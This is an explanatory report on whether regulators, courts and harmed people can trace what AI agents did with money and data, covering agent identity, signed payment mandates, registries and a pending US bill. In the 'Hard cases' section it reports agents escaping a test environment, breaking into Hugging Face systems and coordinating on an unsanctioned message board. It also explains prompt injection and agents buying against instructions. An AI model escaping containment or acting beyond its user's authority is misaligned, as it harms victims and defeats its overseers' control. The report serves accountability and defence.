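# Whether regulators, courts and harmed people can find out what AI agents did with money and data

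## What agents do with money and data, and what it takes to inspect it later

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. A system that finds a flight, enters the passenger's details and pays is an agent, but a chatbot that only recommends a flight is not. People and firms now use agents to shop, book travel, reorder stock, buy data and handle personal files. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. The provider is the company that supplies the agent or the model it runs on. The deployer is an organisation that uses an agent in its own business, such as a bank that uses one to pay invoices.

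When an AI agent spends money it shouldn't or sends data where it shouldn't, a regulator, a court or the person harmed may want to know which agent acted, on whose authority, what it did and why. If a human employee had made the payment, they could at least question the employee. With an agent, the answers depend mostly on records, which are usually split among several companies.

### From an instruction to a payment

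Most current agents are built around a language model, which on its own only produces text. Developers add software that connects the model to tools. Suppose a user asks for a hotel room in Leeds for under £100. The software gives the model this request and a list of available tools, such as a web search, a booking site and a payment service. The model then writes a tool call, which is a single request by an agent to outside software, in a fixed format. The first call might be a search with a city and a date. The surrounding software sends the call and adds the reply to the text that the model works from, and the model writes the next call. This repeats until the model produces a final answer instead. A transcript is the full record of such a run, with its inputs, tool calls, outputs and sometimes the model's written reasoning. The provider or the deployer normally holds the transcript, if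 anyone does.

The model decides this sequence as it goes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) treats that as the difference between today's agents and older automation, whose steps a programmer fixed in advance. An investigator can read the code of an old payroll program and work out what it must have done last March. Finding out what an agent did requires a record of that particular run, because the agent's code isn't enough to reconstruct it.

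Outside companies get far less than the transcript. The booking site receives a request and a credential, which is data that its system accepts as proof of permission, but none of the earlier conversation. One request for a hotel room can pass through the agent's provider, a search company, a booking site, the hotel, a card network and two banks, each with its own log, a time-ordered record of events on its system. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, which a different company may run, the trail gets longer. The sequence of authorisations from the principal down to the last agent is called a delegation chain.

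### How much of this there is

AI agents do not yet handle much money, at least in shopping. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October 2026 that agent purchases would remain "very small" compared with the rest of Visa's business through 2027 (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). Visa had processed 281 billion transactions in the year and did not disclose how many of them agents had started. Hobart-Williams also reports an estimate, cited by Mastercard in July, that agents mediate 0.4% of online purchases worldwide by number and 0.2% by value. If both figures are right, the average agent purchase is about half the value of the average online purchase.

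Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* distinguishes purchases of this kind from payments between pieces of software, often of less than a dollar, for a data lookup or some computing time. Much of this second kind of payment uses x402, an open payment protocol. The buyer's software requests something, and the seller's server replies with a price. The buyer's software then repeats the request with a signed payment authorisation, and an intermediary settles the payment on a public blockchain.

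The ledger is public, so outsiders can count the payments. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted 198.9 million payments since May 2025, worth about $52.7 million. Hodge then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. Hodge could only set bounds on how much of that agents spent. A loose test, which looked for small and varying amounts, gave 7.5%, or about $1.9 million. A strict test, which also required the pattern to last for months and the payer either to appear in a public registry of agents or to use more than one seller, gave 0.6%, or about $150,000. Even with every payment public, Hodge could not narrow this twelvefold range, because a scheduled script and an agent leave identical entries on the ledger.

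Payments leave a record that can be counted, but an agent that reads a file without authorisation may leave no charge on anyone's statement. This is already a practical concern. Blycha and colleagues note that an Australian parliamentary committee opened its advice to the Prime Minister in October 2026 by citing an agent's unauthorised access to data in Medicare, the national health insurance system.

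Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a small, clean example of agents trading with each other. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees, gave each a $100 budget, and had its Claude model interview them about what they wanted to sell and buy. Claude agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office Slack for a week, with no human stepping in. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to exchange the goods. One employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the employee already owned.

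Anthropic was well placed to find out how that happened because it had supplied every agent, run the market, conducted the interviews and written the agents' instructions. Investigators of a purchase on the open internet will rarely find one company that did all of this.

### Three accurate records and a shirt

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives a hypothetical example in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway, and the user challenges the charge. Three records of these events may all be accurate: the retailer's record of an order through the user's account, the agent provider's record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record of the charge.

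It looks at first as though the provider's record ought to win the case for the user. But nothing ties that instruction to that order. The user might have had a change of heart an hour later and told the agent to go ahead, or bought the shirt by hand through the same account, or been running a second agent. The retailer, for its part, did nothing odd. The agent presented a valid permission, which the user may have granted weeks earlier for shopping in general, and the ban on buying never left the provider's system. Luitel's point is that settling the dispute takes an answer that spans all three companies: whether this agent, acting for this person, took this action within the limits of this task. (One proposed remedy is a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user allowed, which would travel with the purchase.)

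For $30, the bank or the shop might just refund the money, but Luitel observes that the same gap could arise with a $40,000 transfer, an appeal against a benefits decision or a repeat prescription. There is also no settled rule about who pays. An interviewee in Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026) described liability for purchases the user never intended as "wide open right now", with companies negotiating it one by one.

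### Legibility

The shirt dispute lacks legibility. Legibility is the extent to which an outsider with a legitimate interest can establish who acted, on what authority, what happened and why. An engineer at the provider who has the transcript may understand the purchase well, but it is legible only as far as the user's bank or a judge could understand it too.

The word comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, whose book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is about how governments made people, land and trade readable to officials who did not live among them. His essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) illustrates the idea with a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Guilford call it the Durham Road and people in Durham call it the Guilford Road, which works for them. But several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher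 given only that name might not know where to send help. The state therefore calls the road Route 77. Similarly, the labels in companies' records of agent activity work well enough inside each firm but can be unclear to outsiders.

Scott also describes how an outsider who has no Route 77 needs a "local tracker", someone from the place who is willing to share what they know. The tracker can mislead the outsider. An investigator who has to ask an agent's provider to interpret the provider's own logs is in the same position, and the provider may be the defendant.

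But the book is better known for its warning that making a thing simple enough for an official to read can damage it. France once taxed houses by counting their doors and windows as a proxy for size. Peasants responded by building with as few openings as they could, and, on Scott's account, their health suffered for more than a century. German foresters who wanted timber they could count replaced mixed forest with rows of a single species. Yields were excellent for most of a century, until the soil was exhausted. Similarly, if a regulator checks only whether a human pressed "approve" for an agent's action, firms might add a button that users press without reading. Scott thought large companies simplify as ruthlessly as states do, except that for companies the simplification has to be profitable. This matters for agent purchases because payment and AI companies are writing many of the record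 formats. They have more reason to include what settles a card dispute cheaply than what a benefits claimant would need.

Illegibility can also harm people, because a state cannot protect them if it cannot see what is happening to them. The economist Brad DeLong argued this in *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010), a reply to Scott also written for Cato Unbound, using a story from the late Roman world. The landlord Flavius Apion had hired men who beat tenants when they displeased him. The emperor Justinian disliked this but could do little about it, partly because Apion also ran the emperor's bureaucracy. DeLong's and Scott's arguments both seem right, but they apply to different decisions. DeLong's applies to whether to demand records of what agents do, and Scott's to what those records should contain.

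Blycha and colleagues use a narrower term, legal legibility, for a legal system's capacity to recognise and regulate an activity by fitting it to legal concepts such as persons, property, rights and liabilities. They argue that for every act of an agent, the law must be able to establish for whom the agent acts, whether that person had authority (and passed it on properly), whether the person had legal capacity, what rights and obligations follow, whether anyone can enforce them, and who is liable for how much. Their example is a payment between a bank's agent and a corporate customer's agent. Each agent holds working keys to the other company's system, but the credit agreement and the limits on what each agent may do are in documents that neither agent can read while it trades. An investigator could have a perfect technical record of that payment and still not know whether it bound the customer.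 Blycha and colleagues also propose their own system for registering agents and checking their authority, so they have an interest in the problem looking large, but lawyers would ask these six questions anyway.

Legibility is often confused with transparency, explainability and accountability. Transparency is openness about a system in general. Anthropic, in the share-offering documents that Blycha and colleagues quote, told investors it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind its user. That disclosure is candid, but it doesn't help someone whose agent bought an unwanted shirt. Explainability is the ability to say why a model produced a particular output. A researcher might show that a model tends to treat "find me" as an order to purchase without knowing whose account was charged. Accountability means that somebody answers for the result. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian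 tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had wrongly told a customer, and did not need to find out why the chatbot had given the wrong answer.

### What a regulator, a court and a harmed person each need

A regulator usually needs to know about patterns rather than a single purchase, such as whether firms are breaking the rules, and whether a provider's agents buy against instructions once in a million tasks or once in fifty. For that it needs records from many firms in a form it can compare and count. Hodge points out that software-to-software payments fall below nearly every threshold for value and above nearly every threshold for number, so controls that firms calibrated for human spending miss them on both measures.

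A court, by contrast, must decide about one event. In a civil case, it usually decides whether a claim is more likely true than not. A finding that a provider's agents misbehave 2% of the time does not establish that a particular agent misbehaved on a particular day. The court needs proof that links a person, a permission and an act. Visa concedes that the evidence rules for card disputes assume there is one clear order to point to. It also finds no settled way to reverse a payment that went wrong when agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour.

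Before harmed people can find out who caused the harm or get their money back, they need to know that they were harmed. Project Deal has the best evidence on this. Anthropic ran its market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs it randomly gave some people a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. On average, Opus got $2.68 more for an item as seller and paid $2.45 less as buyer, where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. They were volunteers from a single company and nobody had cheated them, so this is evidence about whether people notice a worse deal, not about wrongdoing. Anthropic could measure the gap only because it had run the same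 market several times, which an ordinary shopper can't do.

Bystanders are in an even worse position. They have no contract or account with the provider, deployer or principal of the agent that harmed them, as when an agent sends a person's medical file to the wrong address. They have no order number to quote and may not know which company to write to.

An inquiry that served all of these people would have to answer a fairly long list of questions:

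1. Which agent acted, and which person or company answers for it?
2. What had the principal allowed it to do?
3. What did each company write down, and can anyone show that nobody altered it since?
4. Who has the right to obtain those records after the harm?
5. Do the records, put together, establish what happened?
6. Can anyone establish why the agent did it?
7. Can the inquiry finish while the money is still recoverable and the records still exist?
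8. Are there harms across a whole market that no single record would reveal?
9. Would a rule that fixes in advance who pays make some of these questions unnecessary?

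## Identity: which agent acted and who answers for it

If the shop in the shirt dispute asks which agent placed the order, it could get four different correct answers. The first is a model, such as Claude Opus 4.5. The second is a product, such as a shopping assistant that a provider built by giving that model instructions and tools. The third is a running instance, the particular copy that started looking for this shirt at 9:14 on Tuesday. The fourth is a legal person, meaning a human being or a company that a court can order to pay.

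One model can power thousands of products, and a popular product may have a million instances running at once. Only a legal person, such as a company, can refund a customer, but the company's name won't help an investigator much if only one instance's transcript matters. Several legal persons may also have to answer for one agent, because the user, the deployer and the provider each had a part in what it did. For businesses, US consumer protection law partly settles who is responsible. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that a company's liability to consumers extends to what its autonomous agents do.

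### Identification, authentication and authorisation

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) distinguish three tasks in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Identification is establishing which agent a piece of software is supposed to be, authentication is checking that it is that agent, and authorisation is deciding what it may do.

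Authentication usually relies on a digital signature, which uses a pair of keys. The agent's side signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

An agent can pass one of these checks and fail another. The shirt agent could have given its correct name, proved it with a valid signature, and still bought something the user had told it not to buy. A thief who copies an agent's secret key passes authentication as that agent. If an agent logs in to a shop with the user's password, the shop authenticates the user and never learns that an agent was involved.

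### Hard cases

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the evaluation group METR later found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack and more than 1,200 had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate it. The agents were parallel instances of models that OpenAI was testing.

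The number of copies makes little difference to who answers for the attack, since OpenAI ran them all, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to work out what happened. If 700 instances sign their requests with the same key, investigators can't tell them apart in the victim's logs. A fresh identifier for each run would separate them, but a year later it can be traced to a product and an owner only if somebody kept the list that links them. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for a task. An agent probably needs both, with a lasting number for the product and a short-lived one for the instance.

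Sub-agents cause a different problem. Suppose a user's travel agent hires another company's agent to book a ferry. If the travel agent lends out its own credential, the ferry company doesn't know the helper exists. If the helper presents only its own credential, the ferry company can't tell who the user is. An extension to OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to use your account" screens, lets a credential name both the user and the agent now acting, with earlier agents in the chain listed inside. Companies can leave agents off the list, though, and it doesn't show that the user agreed to the helper.

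A provider may also change the model but keep the product's name, and users may not notice, judging by Anthropic's office market. The same company still answers for the agent, and its signatures are still valid. But if an investigator tests the product in March to see whether it tends to buy things when a user asks it only to search, the results may not apply to the model that bought the shirt in October. To be useful for testing, an identifier therefore has to include the model version, and preferably the version of the instructions too.

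The hardest case is an agent that controls a crypto wallet with no known owner. A wallet is essentially a pair of keys, and a person or a program can create one without giving a name. Suppose a developer starts an agent, gives it the secret key to a wallet and disappears. Every payment the agent makes carries a valid signature, and the public ledger permanently records which wallet paid, but anyone the agent harms has nobody to sue.

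Know-your-customer rules require banks and crypto exchanges to verify who their customers are, but they don't cover a wallet that an agent holds for itself, because it isn't an account at a company. An investigator's best chance of learning who is behind the agent is to find a company that dealt with it and knows its customers, such as the exchange that turned the agent's coins into dollars or the cloud company that rented it computing power. A court may be able to reach the money even without a name, because the issuers of the main dollar-backed coins can freeze what a particular address holds.

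Know-your-customer checks at ordinary banks also establish only who opened an account, not whether the account holder, an agent with access or an intruder made a particular payment.

### How an identifier leads back to a person

*Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, made an early proposal for agent identifiers, which would tell a person or program that they are dealing with an agent. When an agent made a payment, for instance, the company running it could send the bank a unique number for the agent, along with facts such as whether the agent met certain security standards. The bank could then refuse the payment or check it more carefully. Chan also thought regulators could count the identifiers to measure how much agents were doing. Hodge could have used such identifiers when trying to separate agents from scheduled scripts on a public ledger.

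Card networks have since built schemes along these lines. Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, and Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a substitute card number, so that the bank can recognise an agent's purchase from the number. In a scheme based on signatures, such as Visa's, the path from the agent to a person runs roughly like this:

1. The agent's provider applies to the card network, which checks the company and lists its public key in a directory.
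2. A user opens an account with the provider and adds a payment card. The user's bank already knows who the user is.
3. The agent visits a shop. The provider's software signs the request, and the signature covers the shop's address, the time and a number that works only once.
4. The shop looks up the public key and checks the signature. The shop now knows that an approved provider's agent sent the request, and that nobody copied it from another shop or from an earlier visit.
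5. If there is a dispute, the shop gives the network the key's reference number and the time of the order. The network names the provider.
6. The provider searches its own logs for the run that made the request, and then for the account that started the run.

Even if the first five steps work, they may lead only to a company. The sixth works only if the provider kept a record linking the request, run and account, and is willing or obliged to hand it over. The signature doesn't show which model was running unless the provider included that information.

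The method for signing requests comes from a general web standard, so sites that don't sell anything can use it too. But there is no single agreed way yet to identify an agent across the web. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) reviews competing proposals, including two independent ones both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's version has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online logins. The version by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White would extend OAuth. A third effort, the AI Identity Management System, belongs to an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group on how running software identifies itself.

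On the public blockchain Ethereum, a standard called ERC-8004 gives each agent a numbered entry in a registry. The entry belongs to a wallet and points to a description of the agent. Anyone can add an entry, and nobody checks who they are. The registry can show that an agent has the same wallet behind it as it did last month, which helps the agent build a reputation. The entry can be used to find the person behind the agent only if the wallet can be traced to that person.

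### A registrar that keeps the name to itself

A seller usually needs to know only that an agent has an owner and that a court could find them, not who the owner is. Number plates work this way, since other drivers can read a plate but only the licensing authority can match it to a name.

A registrar would check the identity of an agent's owner once and issue a signed credential confirming that a verified person owns the agent, without naming that person. The seller would check the registrar's signature and store the credential's number with the order. If the agent then caused harm, the seller or the victim would take that number to the registrar, which would release the name under the conditions set by law, such as a court order.

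How private this system is depends on how it is set up. If sellers have to contact the registrar at every sale, the registrar ends up with a list of everything the agent bought. Sellers can avoid this by checking the signature themselves. If the agent shows every seller the same number, the sellers can combine their records to build a profile of the owner. The registrar should therefore issue a different number for each seller and keep the table that connects them, although a thief who stole that table would get every owner's name.

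The conditions for releasing a name matter at least as much. Britain's vehicle licensing agency doesn't require a court order before it gives keepers' details to private parking companies that want to chase unpaid charges. But if a name can be released only by court order, it is of no practical use to someone with a $30 dispute.

### The AI AGENT Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a pending bill numbered S. 5051, would create a federal register of agent providers. Mark Warner of Virginia, its only listed sponsor, introduced it on July 21, 2026, and the Senate sent it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It appears to have gone no further. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and a senator would have to introduce it again.

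Senator Mark Warner's office had released a discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), for comment on June 29, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same main parts in the introduced bill. The draft covers "custodial user agents", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on their behalf, within limits and with the right to revoke that authority. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Shops, social networks, personal finance services and AI services can all qualify.

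These platforms would have to let a user's chosen agent do what the user could do there, through an interface open to competing agents on fair terms. In return, providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before their agents used the interface. The FTC could allow providers to register by self-certifying, and it or an independent certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The FTC could also revoke the registration of a provider whose agents broke the rules, and it would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

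The agent would owe its user duties like those of a trustee. It would have to protect the user's data and use it only for the service the user asked for, never for advertising or profiling. It could not favour itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express and specific permission, and the second agent would owe the same duties. Users could not waive any of these protections.

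The agent would also have to keep real-time records of what it did for the user and provide them when the user asks. The draft gives no one else, including the seller and the bystander, a right to see the records, and it exempts any that the user has told the agent to delete. A user could have the record of a purchase deleted and then dispute the charge, although a court might hold the deletion against them.

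The register in Warner's draft bill would list the providers of AI agents but not the people their agents work for, although CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* presents it as something people could use to establish human ownership of agents. An investigator would learn which company to ask, but would still need that company's customer records to find the user. The exception is someone who runs an agent purely for themselves, whom the draft treats as a provider and would require to register with the FTC.

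Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill also doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something its user never authorised. The firm gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and ends up with a far more expensive booking than they expected. The bill doesn't address agents that operate the user's browser and appear to the platform as the user, either.

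The draft does very little for bystanders. It tells the FTC to set up a complaints procedure for users, platforms and the agents themselves, but not for anyone else an agent harms. It creates no right to sue. It sets up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from agents' fraud, misuse or genuine mistakes, but the group would consider only harm to businesses and the government.

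### NIST's work on agent identity

The draft would give NIST 180 days to find or write technical standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration, for permissions that users can limit and revoke, and for auditable records. NIST has already begun some of this work. The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Its topics include how to tell agents apart from humans, link each agent to a specific user, log actions under the agent's own identity, and bind an agent's action to a human's approval so that nobody can later deny the link.

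But the paper limits the first phase to agents inside an organisation, where the organisation can control both the agents and the systems they use. The project won't address "external agents from untrusted sources", though later phases could cover public-facing or individual agents. This is a sensible place for engineers to start, but it excludes the shirt purchase, because every customer's agent comes from outside the shop.

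The institute received more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for a November talk by one of the paper's writers (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST has since published a summary of the comments and begun a series of blog posts, including *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In a post based on the comments, NIST said many of the difficulties have troubled identity systems for decades. In September, NIST also completed its guidelines on protecting access tokens, the credentials that agents typically present, from theft and misuse (NIST, 2026).

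These documents still include no agent identity standard. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for superintelligence), a project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, lists the project as soliciting comments and mentions a draft project description as a later step.

### Objections to registering agents

People can now do much online without giving their names, and an agent that carries an identifier everywhere could end that. Flanagan (2026) asks why anyone wants to identify agents, and what identifying them would mean for the people they act for, in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* Chan concedes that records of an agent's actions can reveal a lot about its user, and that whoever collects them could spy on people or sell the data. Chan suggests requiring identifiers only where the stakes are high, as in finance and law,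 and recording less detail, for example that an agent used a tool but not what it sent.

If a registrar keeps a user's name confidential, shops can't see it, but the registrar can, and so can any government with the power to make the registrar disclose it. Someone using an agent to look for an abortion clinic or a lawyer might reasonably want more privacy than that. The case for requiring an identifier is much stronger when an agent moves $40,000 than when it reads a web page.

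A register also gives somebody the power to decide who may run an agent. Chan warned that services might admit only agents from approved companies, leaving users stuck with agents that don't serve them well. Warner's draft tries to prevent this by requiring platforms to admit registered agents on fair terms and to report any agent they turn away under their security standards. The agent's provider could appeal to the FTC. No certification body could belong to a single provider or platform, or get most of its revenue from one.

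These rules restrain the platforms, but the FTC would still hold the register. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, points out that the Supreme Court has upheld the President's power to fire commissioners of independent agencies. Goodman thinks the registration requirement in particular may assume a more independent FTC than now exists. An administration that disliked a provider could try to remove it from the register. The draft allows this only for breaches of the agent's duties, but the meaning of "reasonable expectations" is open to dispute.

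Fraudsters won't register. Chan accepted that people can run agents on their own hardware, that some won't take precautions, and that self-monitoring doesn't address deliberate misuse. Chan therefore proposed putting checks at the services a rogue agent needs. A bank could demand a signature that uniquely identifies the agent, and cloud companies could investigate unusually large uses of computing power. Warner's draft similarly lets platforms refuse any agent whose provider hasn't registered.

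This works against an agent that connects through the channel meant for agents. A fraudster's agent can instead use a browser and a stolen password to pass for a human customer, so registration would do little to catch criminals. It would help more in disputes like the one over the shirt, where a legitimate company's agent made a mistake and the company had no reason to hide.

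## Authority: proving what the user allowed

Suppose the shop in the shirt dispute has traced the order to a well-known provider, and the provider confirms that its agent placed it. The shop still doesn't know whether the user told the agent to buy a shirt. The agent's valid access to the user's account doesn't prove that the user did.

### What an access token proves

When a user connects a shopping agent to a shop through OAuth, the steps are roughly these:

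1. The agent's provider sends the user to the shop's login page with a list of permissions it wants, such as viewing past orders and placing new ones.
2. The user logs in and approves the list. The provider never sees the password.
3. The shop gives the provider an access token, which is a credential for those permissions. The token may expire within hours, but the provider often gets a refresh token too, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again.
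4. The agent attaches the token to each request. The shop checks that the token is genuine, in date and valid for that kind of request.

None of these steps uses the user's instruction for the day, so the agent in Luitel's example could still check out after the user had told it not to buy. The token is good evidence that the agent could place the order, but not that anyone told it to.

The user could have prevented the purchase by letting the agent only view products, if the shop offered that choice. An extension to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests allows much narrower permissions, such as one payment of a set amount to one payee. But the shop has to support it, and the user has to approve each task separately, which people use agents partly to avoid.

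### Signed mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes login standards. It uses mandates, the signed records of what a user allowed. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two types. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers paying for it. (Older descriptions of AP2 refer to "intent" and "cart" mandates.)

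When the user is there to approve the purchase, the steps are:

1. The shop signs a description of the order, with the items and the total.
2. The agent drafts both mandates for that order and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that must not run on a language model.
3. The trusted surface shows the mandates to the user. If the user approves, for instance with a fingerprint, it signs them.
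4. The agent takes the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which is the company that holds the user's card details. That company checks the mandate and releases a payment token for this order.
5. The agent gives the shop the token and the Checkout Mandate. The shop checks the mandate against its own order, and its payment processor checks the payment.
6. The shop and the processor each sign a receipt.

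If the user wants the agent to shop on its own, the user approves "open" mandates, which set limits instead of naming a finished order. The limits can include a list of acceptable items, permitted shops, a price range, a total budget and a range of dates. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the agent's secret key. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs "closed" mandates for that specific order with its secret key and presents both sets. The shop and the credential provider then check the order and the payment against the limits.

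The trusted surface can't run on a language model because of prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent this at present, and treats every agent as a possible attacker. A hijacked agent might still buy the wrong thing, but the protocol is meant to keep the purchase within the limits that the user approved.

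### What a dispute handler could read

The documentation has a worked example with a pair of trainers, the "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". A dispute handler with the full set of records could establish that:

- the open mandates permitted one pair, from one named shop, for up to $200, and expired after an hour;
- the agent signed the closed Checkout Mandate for a $199 pair 19 seconds after the open mandates' timestamp;
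- the order was the one the shop had signed, including its 30-day returns policy;
- the shop and the processor accepted the purchase, if their receipts show success.

The handler can use hashes to confirm that these records belong together. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a document, and changing even one character of the document changes the code. Each mandate contains the hash of the shop's order, and each receipt contains the hash of the corresponding mandate.

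This is far better evidence than an access token. But in the example, the key that signed the open mandates belongs to the agent's provider, not the user. AP2 permits this as long as the provider keeps the key away from the agent and signs only after the user has agreed. The alternative is a credential from a separate issuer, such as the user's bank. A provider's signature is reasonable evidence in a dispute between the user and the shop. If the user says the provider's app never asked for approval, however, the main evidence against the user is a record that the provider itself signed. A dispute handler should therefore first check whose key signed the mandates.

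The documentation is inconsistent even about a simple price limit. It defines the maximum price in cents, and the trainers example correctly gives $200 as 20000, but a shorter example gives the maximum as 100.50. One company's software might read that as $100.50 and another's as just over a dollar.

Preferences are harder still to put into a mandate. The documentation suggests using AP2 to buy, for example, two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A price limit can express the $1,000, but there is no standard limit for "close to the main stage". The agent has to turn that phrase into a list of acceptable seats, and the user has to notice if the list is wrong. The mandates also have no field for the user's original words, so if the user later complains about the seats, the dispute handler will need the provider's transcript to find out what the user asked for.

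In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) describes an agent booking a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised the spending, and every company delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman argues that a signature can prove what the user approved, but not that the agent understood the user's preferences or acted in the user's interest. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft protocol for disputes between agents, similarly separates valid cryptographic proof from proof that a party kept to the contract.

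Some of this is fixable. Wagman would like mandates to include conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", and AP2 lets companies define new kinds of limits. But users can't list every preference in advance, and trying to might take them longer than booking the holiday themselves.

### How OpenAI and Stripe do it

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a rival scheme, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025. In its original version, the user confirms a purchase in ChatGPT. OpenAI then asks a payment company for a token that works for only one seller and one checkout, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The payment company refuses any charge outside those limits.

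OpenAI's method contains a runaway agent about as well as an AP2 mandate does, and it requires less of the shop. But it leaves weaker evidence of what the user allowed, because OpenAI states the limits to the payment company and the user signs nothing that the shop or the bank could check themselves. An investigator would have to rely on OpenAI's logs to show that the user pressed "buy".

OpenAI has since dropped its first attempt at checkout inside ChatGPT. In November 2026 it launched ChatGPT Wallet, which Wagman says still requires a person to approve every purchase. That makes disputes about authority much simpler, because a person has approved each specific order. Wagman thinks this safeguard won't and shouldn't last, since an agent that needs approval for every purchase is just "a faster checkout button".

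### The shirt and Luitel's five conditions

Luitel lists five things that would have to be in place for someone to settle the shirt dispute. In Luitel's version of the task, the agent may search for 15 minutes, may not buy anything, and may not pass purchasing power to another agent. AP2 meets some of the conditions:

1. **A signed record that ties together the user's account, the agent and the task.** AP2 does most of this for a purchase, because the open mandates combine the approval, the agent's key and the limits. But an agent that is only supposed to search needs no mandate, so the user's ban on buying stays in the provider's records.
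2. **Limits specific to the task.** AP2 has standard limits for price, shop, item and date, but none for a 15-minute search or for hiring another agent. It doesn't need one for "no purchase", since a shop that insists on a mandate will turn away an agent without one.
3. **A link between the different companies' records.** The hash of the order connects the mandates and receipts. The connection starts at the checkout, though, and doesn't reach back to what the user typed.
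4. **A check before each action.** AP2 meets this for purchases made through it. If the shop also accepts an old access token and a saved card, the agent can still buy the shirt that way.
5. **Records that reveal later changes.** The signatures on the mandates and receipts do this, but a company can still delete the whole record.

If every shop used AP2, the user's best evidence would be the shop's inability to produce a Checkout Mandate for the shirt. But a mandate could also be missing because the shop deleted it after six months. Luitel notes that AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep these records, how anyone can retrieve them later, or who bears the loss. AP2 explicitly leaves retention and retrieval outside its scope, although it suggests that the order's hash could one day be used to request a mandate automatically.

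EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments made by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), it would let the companies involved in a card payment look up what the consumer authorised.

### Two sub-agents and five dollars

Authority is harder to trace when an agent hires other agents. Suppose a user gives a research agent $5 to buy data. The agent hires one sub-agent to get company accounts and another to get news articles, and buys nothing itself.

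If the research agent gives each of its two sub-agents a fresh $5 limit, they can spend $10 between them. If each then hires two more on the same terms, the six sub-agents can spend $30 in total without any of them breaking its own limit. Each could show valid permission for everything it bought.

If the sub-agents inherit the user's limit instead, they may spend only $5 in total. Once the accounts agent has spent $4, the news agent has $1 left. But unless somebody keeps a running total, each sub-agent compares only its own spending with $5, and together they can spend $10. Even a running total can fail if both agents check it at the same moment, see $5 remaining, and spend $4 each. To prevent this, whoever keeps the total has to set aside the money for each payment before approving it.

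The research agent could also split the money, giving $2 to the accounts agent and $3 to the news agent. Nobody would then need to keep a running total across companies, but the news agent couldn't spend any money the accounts agent had left over.

Suppose the two sub-agents did spend $8. The companies running the accounts agent and the news agent can each truthfully show a $4 purchase under a $5 limit. To prove the overspend, the user has to get both records and show that both permissions came from the same $5. Luitel's proposal would help because it would require any authority passed to another agent to keep the original task reference and stay within the original limit. An investigator could then add up every payment with that reference.

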